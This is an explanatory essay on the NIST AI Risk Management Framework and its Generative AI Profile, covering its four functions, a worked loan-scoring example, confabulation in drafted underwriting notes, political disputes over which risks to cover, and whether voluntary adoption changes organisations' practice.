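# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile

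## Where the framework came from and how its four functions work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 as guidance for organisations that build, buy or use artificial intelligence. The framework sets out how to look for the harm an AI system might do, measure it, and decide what to do about it. In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content.

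NIST is a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce that calibrates instruments, sells reference materials and writes technical guidance. It does not regulate AI and cannot require companies to follow the framework. Version 1.0 is still current, though NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes it as under revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework, according to a notice on the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary*. Federal agencies have begun to call AI "super intelligence" under an executive order of autumn 2026. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), now uses the new name but still lists the framework under its old one.

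### The mandate and the drafting

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The Act was part of that year's defence authorisation bill, which Congress passed over a presidential veto on 1 January 2021, according to *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*. The provision, U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020), gave NIST's director two years to work with public and private bodies on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". It lists what the framework must contain, including common definitions of terms such as safety, privacy and bias, and methods for assessing systems and reducing their risks. It also forbids NIST to require any particular product, and it creates no inspections, penalties or reporting duties.

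The chronology in NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) begins with a request for information in July 2021. A concept paper followed in December, then two full drafts in 2022, each with a workshop. NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023, 25 days after Congress's two-year deadline. NIST said in its release that drafting had taken 18 months and that it had received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. The framework omits one item on Congress's list, case studies of implementation. NIST instead points readers to examples on its website.

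### Risk, harm and trustworthiness

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (NIST AI 100-1, 2023) defines risk as a composite of the probability that an event occurs and the magnitude of its consequences. Consequences can be good or bad, and NIST wants organisations to look for both, but most of the text concerns harm. It groups harms by whether they affect people (as individuals, communities or a whole society), organisations, or wider systems and ecosystems, including the natural environment.

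The framework contains no formula for combining probability and magnitude, but the *Govern* chapter of the Playbook, NIST's online companion of suggested actions, describes a typical approach as multiplying the two (risk ≈ impact × likelihood). This is convenient, but it has the well-known defect that, on five-point scales, a disaster that will almost never happen (5 × 1) scores the same as a nuisance that happens constantly (1 × 5). An organisation that ranks its risks this way needs another rule for unlikely disasters.

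Trustworthiness is the quality that all this work should increase, and NIST divides it into seven characteristics.

| Characteristic | What it means | What a lender might ask of a loan-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does its intended job and goes on doing it without failure | Do applicants with good scores repay? |
| Safe | Under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Seldom the main worry here |
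| Secure and resilient | It resists attack and copes with unexpected events | Could an outsider extract applicants' data? |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system, and somebody answers for its results | Do applicants know that a model scored them? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means | Can staff tell an applicant why the score was low? |
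| Privacy-enhanced | The design protects anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal information | Which personal data does the model really need? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with harmful bias and discrimination | Does the model refuse one group far more often? |

Validity and reliability are a necessary condition for trustworthiness, while accountability and transparency relate to all the others. NIST acknowledges that the seven characteristics will often conflict. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which in turn affects judgements about fairness. NIST writes that analysis can reveal a trade-off and its size but cannot settle it. The choice depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it. Two competent teams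 with the same test results could therefore follow the framework faithfully and reach different decisions.

### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The main part of the framework, which NIST calls the Core, has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Govern has 6 categories and 19 subcategories, Map has 5 and 18, Measure has 4 and 22, and Manage has 4 and 13. Each subcategory describes an outcome the organisation should achieve. MAP 1.5, for instance, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." It does not specify who determines them or at what level, and many of the other subcategories are similar. Organisations may adopt all the subcategories or only some. Once they have a governance structure, they may take the functions in any order, although NIST expects most to begin with Map.

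Govern concerns the organisation as a whole. The board, senior management, and legal and compliance staff do this work, which produces policies, training, a list of the AI systems in use and clearly assigned responsibilities. Under GOVERN 1.1, the organisation understands, manages and documents its legal obligations. GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. GOVERN 6.1 extends the policies to software and data from outside suppliers, whose risk tolerance may differ from the buyer's.

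NIST describes Govern as running through the other three functions, and the subcategories show why. Human oversight under MAP 3.5 follows policies that come from Govern. Testers working under MEASURE 2.6 compare a system's remaining safety risk with a tolerance that someone with the authority to do so must already have set. MANAGE 1.1 calls for a decision on whether to go ahead but doesn't name a decision-maker, so without GOVERN 2.3 nobody would be responsible for making it. Govern also stays in place between systems, while the other three functions can start afresh with each new one, so it is where an organisation would correct recurring faults.

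Map establishes what a particular system is for and whom it could affect. Designers and product managers do this with specialists in the field of use, impact assessors and, ideally, people from the communities concerned. They record the system's intended purpose, setting and relevant laws (MAP 1.1), the costs of its errors, including non-financial ones (MAP 3.2), and the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify (MAP 5.1). The organisation should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build or deploy the system.

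Under Measure, staff test the system for the risks identified under Map, before release and regularly afterwards. NIST calls this TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). It recommends separating the people who build a model from those who check it, and MEASURE 1.3 calls for internal experts from outside the development team, independent assessors, or both. MEASURE 2 is the longest category in the Core, with 13 subcategories covering all seven trustworthiness characteristics; fairness and bias, for example, come under MEASURE 2.11. The organisation ends up with documented test results and a list of the risks that it will not or cannot measure (MEASURE 1.1).

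The framework provides no metrics or pass marks. NIST explains that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, that laboratory results may not hold in real use, and that people can game or oversimplify metrics. These are fair reasons, but they mean that the largest of the four functions lists subjects to test and leaves each organisation to work out the tests.

In the Manage function, the organisation uses the results to make decisions and set a budget. Executives decide whether the system achieves its purpose and should proceed (MANAGE 1.1). For each high-priority risk, the organisation then chooses whether to mitigate it, transfer it (for example, through insurance), avoid it or accept it (MANAGE 1.3). Operators monitor the system in use, and someone has the duty and the means to switch it off if it behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use (MANAGE 2.4). The organisation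 produces response plans, monitoring plans and a record of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment and falls on users and the people affected.

The framework's closest thing to a fixed limit is outside the Core, in the chapter on setting priorities. NIST writes that if a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage that risk. Its examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm already occurring, and catastrophic risk. This adds a separate rule for disasters, which multiplying probability by magnitude does not provide. But the organisation itself decides whether its system presents such a risk.

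### A loan-scoring model from start to finish

Suppose a lender wants a statistical model to score applicants for personal loans, a job its loan officers now do by hand. (All the lender's figures are illustrative.)

Under Govern, the lender's board makes the head of consumer lending accountable for the model, and the compliance team enters it in the inventory of AI systems. The lawyers have a harder task because the law they must track under GOVERN 1.1 is changing. One example is disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to drop disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the Justice Department repealed its regulations on it. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a paper from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, describes and criticizes this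 change. According to the Playbook's Govern chapter, techniques that use demographic data to reduce bias may themselves conflict with the ban on intentional discrimination.

If the lender is a national bank, it also answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In April 2026 the OCC and two other regulators revised their guidance on the risks of models, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The OCC expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

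For Map, the project team writes down the model's purpose, the kinds of applicant, and the two errors the model can make, which are approving people who will not repay and refusing people who would. The team then scores risks by multiplying impact by likelihood, as in the Playbook. Wrongful refusal gets an impact of 4 out of 5 and a likelihood of 3, for a score of 12. A leak of applicants' data gets an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1, for a score of 5, so the team tests refusals first.

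The lender must also set its risk tolerance, which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It decides that no more than 4% of approved borrowers may default, and that no group's approval rate may fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The second limit is based on the four-fifths rule, which NIST (2022) discusses in its guidance on bias in AI. That rule comes from federal guidelines on hiring, and nothing in the framework makes it the right one for loans.

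The project could sensibly end here, at the first go/no-go question, if the lender mainly wanted to reach people with no credit history but had no data on them.

It goes ahead, and for Measure, analysts who had no part in building the model run it on 10,000 past applications.

| Illustrative test | Lender's limit | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults among approved borrowers | At most 4% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
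| Approval rate, group A | None | 60% | 57% |
| Approval rate, group B | None | 42% | 48% |
| Group B's rate divided by group A's | At least 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

There are two difficulties with these numbers. First, the lender knows who repaid only among the people its loan officers accepted, so it cannot check whether the model would have been right about those they refused. NIST lists missing "ground truth" of this kind among the ways AI risks differ from those of ordinary software, and the analysts record the gap under MEASURE 1.1. Second, the analysts cannot compute the approval ratio without knowing or estimating which group each applicant belongs to. The fairness test therefore needs personal data that the lender would do without under a strict view of privacy.

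The main decision not to deploy falls under MANAGE 1.1. The first version predicts repayment well but misses the approval limit, and the head of consumer lending turns it down. The lender could abandon the model and keep relying on its loan officers, since MANAGE 2.1 has organisations consider workable alternatives that do not use AI. Instead, the team removes one variable, time at current address, and tests again. The revised version meets both limits, but its default rate is half a percentage point higher, a small example of the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The lender accepts the increase and records the remaining risk. It then launches the model with monthly checks, a way for refused applicants to appeal (MEASURE 3.3) and a named manager who can turn it off.

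Suppose a rival lender tests the same first version but has set its approval limit at 0.65. The model passes, and the rival deploys it with an equally complete file. Nothing in the framework makes either lender wrong, because NIST states that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance. Organisations should follow any limits established by law, regulators or their profession, and define their own "reasonable" tolerance where there are none. Bank supervisors do not necessarily set one either. An OCC manual for examiners (2026), written chiefly for generative systems and AI agents, does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI and leaves them to handle AI risks within their existing risk framework.

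There is a good case for leaving these limits to each organization. A single limit could hardly suit loan scoring, medical diagnosis and video compression, and a measurement agency has no obvious authority to decide how much unequal treatment a society should tolerate. But if a lender says it follows the AI RMF, an applicant still can't tell how much unfairness the lender has decided to accept. The applicant would need to see the lender's limits, and the lender also decides whether to publish them.

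### The Playbook, profiles and crosswalks

The framework's 72 subcategories each describe an outcome in one sentence, with little detail on how to achieve it, so NIST provides a Playbook with more guidance. For each subcategory, it offers a short explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and further reading. Under GOVERN 1.6, for example, it says an inventory of models might include documentation, links to source code, incident plans and the names of the people responsible. The Playbook's *Manage* chapter says that AI may not be the right solution to a business problem, and suggests keeping a catalogue of past failed designs. NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and organisations may use as much or as little of it as they like.

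The Playbook still refers readers to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on model risk. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that regulators replaced the letter in April 2026. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after it revises the framework.

A profile adapts the Core to a particular setting, and NIST describes several kinds. A use-case profile covers one application, such as hiring or fair housing; the lender could write one for consumer credit. A cross-sectoral profile, such as the Generative AI Profile, covers a technology that many industries use. An organisation can also write a current profile of what it does now and a target profile of what it wants to do, then use the gaps between them to plan its work. NIST does not prescribe a template for any of these. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a new profile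 on critical infrastructure.

Crosswalks are tables that match parts of the framework to parts of another standard or law, which helps organizations avoid duplicate work. A company seeking certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, could use one to see which of its existing records apply to both the standard and the framework.

### The older Risk Management Framework

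People confuse the AI RMF with NIST's older Risk Management Framework, a process for securing information systems and protecting privacy. The older framework has seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. All seven are required for the process to succeed, according to a NIST quick-start guide (2024), whereas users of the AI RMF may choose among its subcategories. At the authorise step, a senior official must formally accept the risk before a system goes into operation. The closest equivalent in the AI RMF, MANAGE 1.1, is much looser.

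The two frameworks also differ in scope. A loan model could meet every security control and still reject creditworthy applicants because of where they live. NIST therefore recommends the older framework for the "secure and resilient" characteristic, but notes that guidance from before the AI RMF could not adequately manage harmful bias. The AI RMF is closer in form to the agency's Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks, which also consist of outcomes, as NIST has told Congress.

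The AI RMF also has a different legal basis. NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* explains that federal information-security law allows the Secretary of Commerce to make standards for federal information systems compulsory, based on NIST's work. The 2020 Act gives no such power over the AI RMF. Representative Ted Lieu's U.S. House bill, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), would require federal agencies to use the framework, but private lenders could still choose whether to use it.

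## The Generative AI Profile and the dispute over which risks to cover

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 270 days to have NIST write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST published this companion, the Generative AI Profile, on 26 July 2024, the last day allowed. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but NIST still offers the Profile on the framework's main page.

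NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What NIST means by it |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence, including output that contradicts the prompt or itself |
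| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement and stereotyping, or advice on self-harm and crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks, misuse or unwelcome inference of personal information |
| Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from the computing that models need |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too uniform |
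| Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much or too little, or growing attached to it |
| Information integrity | Cheaper production of content that blurs fact and fiction, including disinformation campaigns |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks with the help of AI, and new ways to attack AI systems |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
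| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody can trace or has properly vetted |

Most of the Profile consists of 212 suggested actions, which cover 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. Each action has an identifier that shows which subcategory it belongs to. MS-2.5-003, for example, is the third action under MEASURE 2.5, the subcategory on showing that a system is valid and reliable. (GV, MP and MG stand for Govern, Map and Manage.) NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses.

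The other 23 have none because NIST drew its material from a public working group that discussed only four topics: governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure. Governance covers familiar matters such as acceptable-use policies and supplier contracts. Content provenance means using methods such as watermarks or metadata to record where content came from and how it has been altered.

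NIST warns that passing a professional licensing exam does not show that a model will be reliable in the profession. It recommends red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and trials with real users. NIST also wrote in 2024 that there was no formal channel for reporting incidents, only public databases that set their own criteria, some of them based on the amount of media coverage.

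Because of its choice of topics, the Profile covers some risks noticeably more than others. About a third of its 212 actions are tagged for information integrity, the risk closest to content provenance, while 18 are tagged for confabulation, which worries most ordinary business users more.

### Confabulation in a lender's underwriting notes

Suppose the lender with the loan-scoring model now wants a language model to draft underwriting notes, the short memos in which a loan officer sets out an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and recommends a decision. The model reads the file and writes a draft, which a loan officer checks and signs. In an early trial, one draft includes a missed payment in March that does not appear in the applicant's bank statements.

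NIST says such errors result naturally from how these models work. A language model predicts the next word from patterns in its training data, and a missed payment is a plausible detail in an underwriting note. The confident wording makes the loan officer more likely to believe it.

GV-1.3-002 suggests setting minimum performance thresholds for the go/no-go decision. The lender allows at most 0.5% of the factual statements in the drafts to lack support in the applicant's file. MS-2.5-003 suggests checking the sources and citations in a system's output, so analysts check 500 drafts with 12 factual statements each. They find 48 unsupported statements out of 6,000, or 0.8%, so the system fails. The team changes it so that every statement must cite a page of the file. In a second test, they find 18 unsupported statements, or 0.3%.

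The result looks worse when counted by note instead of by statement. If the 18 errors fall in different notes, 3.6% of notes contain one. At 2,000 applications a month, 72 applicants would have a false statement in their file each month. A limit of 0.5% of notes would have stopped the launch. The Profile lets the lender choose both the limit and whether to count statements or notes.

After launch, the lender rechecks 100 random notes a month, following MG-4.1-002, which covers monitoring deployed systems for confabulation and other risks. Under MG-4.3-002, it also logs errors and near-misses, such as an invented debt that a loan officer spots before signing. The log can miss problems that loan officers overlook, and NIST warns elsewhere in the Profile of automation bias, which is excessive deference to automated systems. If logged near-misses fall, the model may have improved or the officers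 may have stopped checking, and the lender needs the random sample to tell which.

No Map action is tagged for confabulation. The closest is MP-2.3-003, on fact-checking generated content, but NIST lists it under information integrity, one of the risks whose coverage the Trump administration has put in doubt.

### What the White House asked NIST to remove

The instruction about misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change is a single line in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Read literally, it would change rather little. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the AI RMF does not specifically mention misinformation. The Profile does, but the Action Plan doesn't name the Profile, and NIST refers only to version 1.0 in its notice about the revision.

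If NIST reads the line as being about subjects and not words, it reaches three of the twelve risks.

| Subject | Where it arises in the AI RMF | Where it arises in the Profile | Actions with that risk's tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | No specific mention | Information integrity | About a third of 212 |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | GOVERN 3 and MAP 1.2 on diverse teams; arguably MEASURE 2.11 on fairness and bias | Harmful bias or homogenization | Just over a quarter |
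| Climate change | MEASURE 2.12 on environmental impact | Environmental impacts | 4 |

Neighbouring risks would feel it too. NIST's account of hateful content includes stereotyping, and it describes confabulation as a source of misinformation.

The two readings differ most over misinformation. NIST could easily delete the word, which occurs in just three suggested actions (MP-5.1-002, MS-1.1-002 and MG-2.2-005). But removing information integrity from the list of risks would leave about 70 actions without one of their tags, and some with no tag at all. Many of these actions concern watermarks, metadata and other ways of tracing content. On the environment, NIST discusses energy, water and carbon without using the phrase "climate change", so a search for that phrase would miss the subject.

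The instruction does not define DEI, so it is harder to tell which passages refer to it. The recommendation in MAP 1.2 that teams "reflect demographic diversity" plainly does, but the lender's comparison of approval rates under MEASURE 2.11 may or may not, depending on the definition.

### The argument for keeping the contested risks

NIST limited the Profile to risks supported by empirical evidence, and bias and false information easily met that standard in 2024. NIST cites image generators that showed too few women, people from racial minorities and disabled people when users asked for pictures of CEOs, doctors or judges. A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. The evidence for the weapons risk was weaker then, as the studies NIST cited found that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered.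 Yet the Action Plan, as CSET summarises it, calls for more government testing for weapons risks. If the same standard of evidence applied to every risk, all of these would stay in the Profile.

Another argument is that the harms remain whatever the guidance calls them. If a model invents missed payments more often for applicants who write in a non-standard dialect, those applicants lose loans, and the lender will find out only if somebody compares error rates between groups. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights has criticised the federal retreat from disparate-impact rules. As binding rules weaken, voluntary guidance on testing for unequal results matters more.

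The environmental passages are the weakest part of the contested text. NIST compares the carbon emitted in training one language model with that of 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York. The figure seems to come from a 2019 paper by Strubell and colleagues, where it covers an automated search for a better model design, not a single training run. NIST also concedes that there is no agreed method for estimating these impacts, but that is an odd reason for it to drop the subject, since developing measurement methods is part of its job.

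### The argument for removing them

The administration bases its position on free speech. In the Action Plan, the White House argues that AI will profoundly affect how people learn, work and consume media, and that government policy must not interfere with free expression. On this view, misinformation is an awkward category for a federal agency because somebody has to decide what is false. A company that hopes for federal contracts may take a voluntary suggestion to screen for misinformation as a hint to suppress lawful opinions, and state laws that cite the framework make that hint stronger.

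The argument over DEI is about accuracy. Trump signed an order against "woke AI" on the day the Action Plan appeared. *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) reports the administration's reasoning that DEI distorts facts about sex and race, and that AI should not sacrifice reliability to it. The order gives the example of an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. That was a real failure, and it came from an attempt to correct the bias that NIST describes in the Profile.

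NIST's text gives the critics some support. In a footnote, NIST accepts that harm presumes a baseline, and that people who disagree about the baseline can therefore disagree about when a difference between groups counts as harm. As a measurement agency, NIST could reasonably decline to choose a baseline.

These are good reasons to rewrite particular passages but weaker reasons to remove whole subjects. The free-speech worry applies to MG-2.2-005, which suggests reviewing output for potential misinformation, but it has little bearing on a lender that checks its own notes against bank statements. The error with the Vikings is harmful bias in the plain sense of the words, and a tester would catch it by looking at how the model treats different groups, which is the kind of test listed under MEASURE 2.11.

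### Advanced models, agents and suppliers

Researchers on advanced AI instead complain that the documents cover too little. NIST's evidence rule expressly left out the "speculative risks" of more advanced future systems. The rule keeps guesswork out of the Profile, but it also means that a risk enters the text only after someone has demonstrated it, which is too late for a catastrophe. The Profile does suggest a plan for testing weapons and cyber capabilities before an organisation develops highly capable models (GV-1.3-003) and a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007). Neither item gives the test result that should trigger the halt.

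A University of California, Berkeley, profile by Barrett and colleagues is meant to fill that gap for developers of general-purpose models. It keeps the framework's four functions. Under the 2025 edition, developers should set thresholds for unacceptable risk (MAP 1.5), ask whether the model could cause catastrophic harm (MAP 5.1), and revisit both before each major go/no-go decision. Developers would still choose their own thresholds, so the profile does not fix the framework's central weakness, but it does make it harder to reach a launch decision without a written threshold.

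AI agents, which take actions such as sending messages or making purchases with limited supervision, raise a separate problem. If the lender lets its note-writing model request missing documents and order credit reports, an invented debt might trigger a letter to the applicant before any loan officer has read the draft. Only one of the Profile's 212 actions (MS-2.7-001) mentions autonomous agents, and it lists them among security threats. By spring 2026 NIST had announced no profile for agents, according to *NIST AI 600-1*, an unsigned online guide to the Profile, though NIST was planning security controls for them.

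The OCC's manual for bank examiners gives some idea of what an agent profile would add. It has chapters on permitted uses, when a person must be in or on the loop, and sorting agents into tiers by risk. These terms usually mean that a person approves each action (in the loop) or watches and can step in (on the loop). For the lender, such a profile would mean listing what the model may do unaided, recording what it did, and having a person sign off before any letter goes out.

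Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, object that the AI RMF mainly considers one organisation using one system and mentions supply chains only in passing. They credit the Berkeley profile with giving supply chains more weight. They propose a simple inventory that divides a system into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and records who created, hosts and uses each part. The lender's inventory would show that its note-writer depends on a vendor's model, that vendor's training data, a cloud host, a document-search tool and instructions that the lender's own staff wrote. When a false debt appears in a note, the lender could use the inventory to identify whom to ask about it.

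Their criticism applies more to the AI RMF than to the Profile, which includes supplier risk among its twelve risks and lists ten suggested actions under GOVERN 6.1 alone. But those actions are written from the viewpoint of a single buyer. NIST mentions algorithmic monoculture in another footnote, where many lenders rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. If the lender and its rival buy the same note-writer, both may refuse an applicant whom it misdescribes, and neither company's tests would reveal the pattern.

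NIST has since taken up several of these subjects outside the framework. In November 2026 it asked for comments on its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where uplift means how much a model adds to what a person could already do. A draft report from NIST (2026), open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks on AI agents and the defences against them. NIST's work on incidents responds to the Action Plan. According to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people met in May to discuss cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. They left NIST to clarify how responsibilities are divided among developers, deployers and users. NIST evidently no longer regards such risks as too speculative to work on, but a company that reads only the AI RMF and the Profile would not learn this.

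### The revision, the concept note and the change to "SI"

The notices about the revision, on the main framework page and in NIST's online edition, give no date for a new version and describe no changes beyond those in the Action Plan. They contradict some websites that say version 1.1 or 2.0 is finished.

*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page plan of 7 April 2026, proposes a profile for operators of critical infrastructure. It is the clearest sign of where NIST might take the framework. The plan's examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested limits, diagnostic tools with a "bill of materials" listing their AI components, and robots with controllers that fail safely. The profile would also help operators state their requirements to suppliers. Raymond Sheh is also the first author of the supply-chain criticism, so at least one of the framework's critics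 is now helping to extend it.

The note contains no suggested actions yet, and in April NIST was recruiting volunteers to comment on the work. In the note, NIST promises to address the AI RMF's trustworthiness characteristics, which include fairness, but none of the eight examples concerns bias.

Trump's order of 29 September 2026 changed the term "AI" to "super intelligence", or "SI". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, so "SI" covers the same systems and agencies need not rewrite old documents. The lender's note-writer is now called SI, but its risks and the suggested actions are the same.

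NIST has applied the order unevenly. Its SI programme now advertises more than 40 years of expertise in "SI-related research", but the contact address on the same page still belongs to the "NIST AI RMF Team". The order could still have legal effects, because it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to existing statutes. If Congress adopted a narrower or wider definition, that would change which systems the law covers.

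A published draft of the revised framework would show whether NIST has changed only the wording or also the outcomes. NIST could remove "demographic diversity" from MAP 1.2 but keep the request for broad expertise, and the lender would run the same tests as before. If NIST removed MEASURE 2.11, the framework would no longer cover the comparison of approval rates that stopped the first loan-scoring model. The draft would also show whether agents and suppliers get their own subcategories. Whether NIST will keep information integrity would probably remain unknown until it revised the Profile too, because that risk appears there.

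## Whether voluntary use changes what organisations do

NIST cannot require organisations to follow its framework, so revising the wording will matter only if they choose to act on it. Supporters believe the framework changes behaviour because it gives lawyers, engineers and managers a shared way to work on AI risk. Critics reply that a company can write every document NIST suggests without changing how it runs its systems. There is fair evidence that organisations use the framework, but much less evidence that using it prevents harm.

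### The case for a voluntary framework

Supporters argue first that people need a common vocabulary. At a lender, an engineer may use "bias" to mean a statistical error while a lawyer uses it to mean unlawful discrimination, and the two can leave a meeting thinking they agree. The U.S. Department of the Treasury says in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* that inconsistent terms and uneven practice have made AI harder to govern in finance. In February 2026 it therefore released a lexicon of AI terms and a financial-sector version of the AI RMF.

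The framework can also improve testing. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it as a "north star" for companies that want auditable tests. Testers who have done the Map work know a system's users, data and likely harms, so they can focus on failures that would matter instead of trying hostile prompts at random. With the lender's note-writer, for example, they would test whether it can be made to invent debts before testing for swearing.

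The Generative AI Profile has served as a test plan. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an October 2024 exercise run by the testing group Humane Intelligence and an unnamed US government partner. Two teams attacked office software from four model owners, looking for failures in six categories of risk.

The framework is also attractive because it prescribes no product or test, so it suits any sector. NIST is taking the same approach in a draft standard on AI testing, which it plans to offer to standards bodies. NIST says organisations using the standard will define their own requirements and objectives. TechNet (2025), a trade association whose members include leading AI developers, welcomed this "overarching" approach. But its members would bear much of the cost of stricter rules, so its approval is weak evidence that the looser approach works.

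Companies could use the framework without waiting for a law. When it was released in January 2023, a lender could start by listing its models and naming an executive responsible for them, and add the rest later. Binding rules would have needed agreed limits and tests, which experts still lack. This is a good reason to have voluntary guidance, but it doesn't show that adopting the guidance makes companies safer.

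### Who uses it, and how

Companies have no duty to tell NIST that they use the framework, so estimates of its reach depend on self-reports. These are hard to interpret because companies may choose which of the 72 subcategories to adopt. A company that has adopted five and one that has adopted them all can both truthfully say in a survey that they follow the AI RMF. It would be more useful to ask companies which subcategories they have adopted and whether doing so has ever led them to delay or cancel a system.

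Company documents are also weak evidence that using the framework changes what organisations do. Microsoft has organised its responsible AI reports around Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which shows that a large developer finds the structure useful, but not which of its decisions would have been different without it. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) reports that many organisations believe they follow NIST's principles but discover gaps when they apply them to language models. KPMG has a commercial interest in finding such gaps because it sells help with closing them.

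The financial-sector version that Treasury released gives a better view of what companies need in practice. More than 100 financial entities, from community banks to multinational insurers, took part in the work. It is still voluntary (Braswell, 2026, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*). Its publisher is the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations. The institute's *Response to Consultation* explains that NIST's text stops at subcategories, and that the financial version adds a fourth level of concrete control objectives, sample controls and expected evidence.

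There are 230 control objectives: 81 under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. A firm first fills in a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. Twenty-one objectives apply at the lowest stage and all 230 at the highest. Each objective comes with five sample controls and four examples of evidence that a control works.

Our lender built its own loan-scoring model and uses it for credit decisions, so it would probably be in the highest stage. Under objective GV-1.1.1, which expands on GOVERN 1.1 (legal obligations), it would update its policies, align daily operations with them and verify compliance as the law changes. That is easier to check than NIST's one-sentence outcome, but it still describes a procedure, which a lender could carry out in full while keeping a bad model.

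The questionnaire is also a self-assessment, and a firm that places itself a stage too low gets a shorter list. Even so, the financial version is a real improvement. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* quotes the industry council behind it as calling it "an operationalization" of NIST's framework. Its existence also supports part of the critics' case, because the industry would probably not have written 230 control objectives if banks could already work directly from the subcategories.

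### Documents without effect

The AI RMF sets no thresholds and requires no audit, so an outsider has no assurance that a company's documents match its practice. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) describes how questions can then turn into checkboxes, managers sign approvals, and the organisation becomes very good at proving that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. Marks bases this on a career in technology risk and gives no figures.

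Other industries rely less on companies' own paperwork. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points to clinical trials and aviation, where mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting produce information that private incentives would not. The AI RMF recommends some of these practices but allows in-house assessors.

Documents can still change a decision. The lender turned down its first loan-scoring model because someone had written down a limit before the test and an executive was prepared to enforce it. The model would have gone into use if no executive had read the limit.

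In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tried to find where a framework's guidance fails to carry through to decisions. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play employees of a consumer lender. Each prompt included the AI RMF and assigned the model one of four roles: a senior executive for the whole enterprise, a business-line executive, a middle manager, or the owner of the AI system. The employee had to deal with a problem in either a model that scores underwriting risk or a language-model assistant for underwriters.

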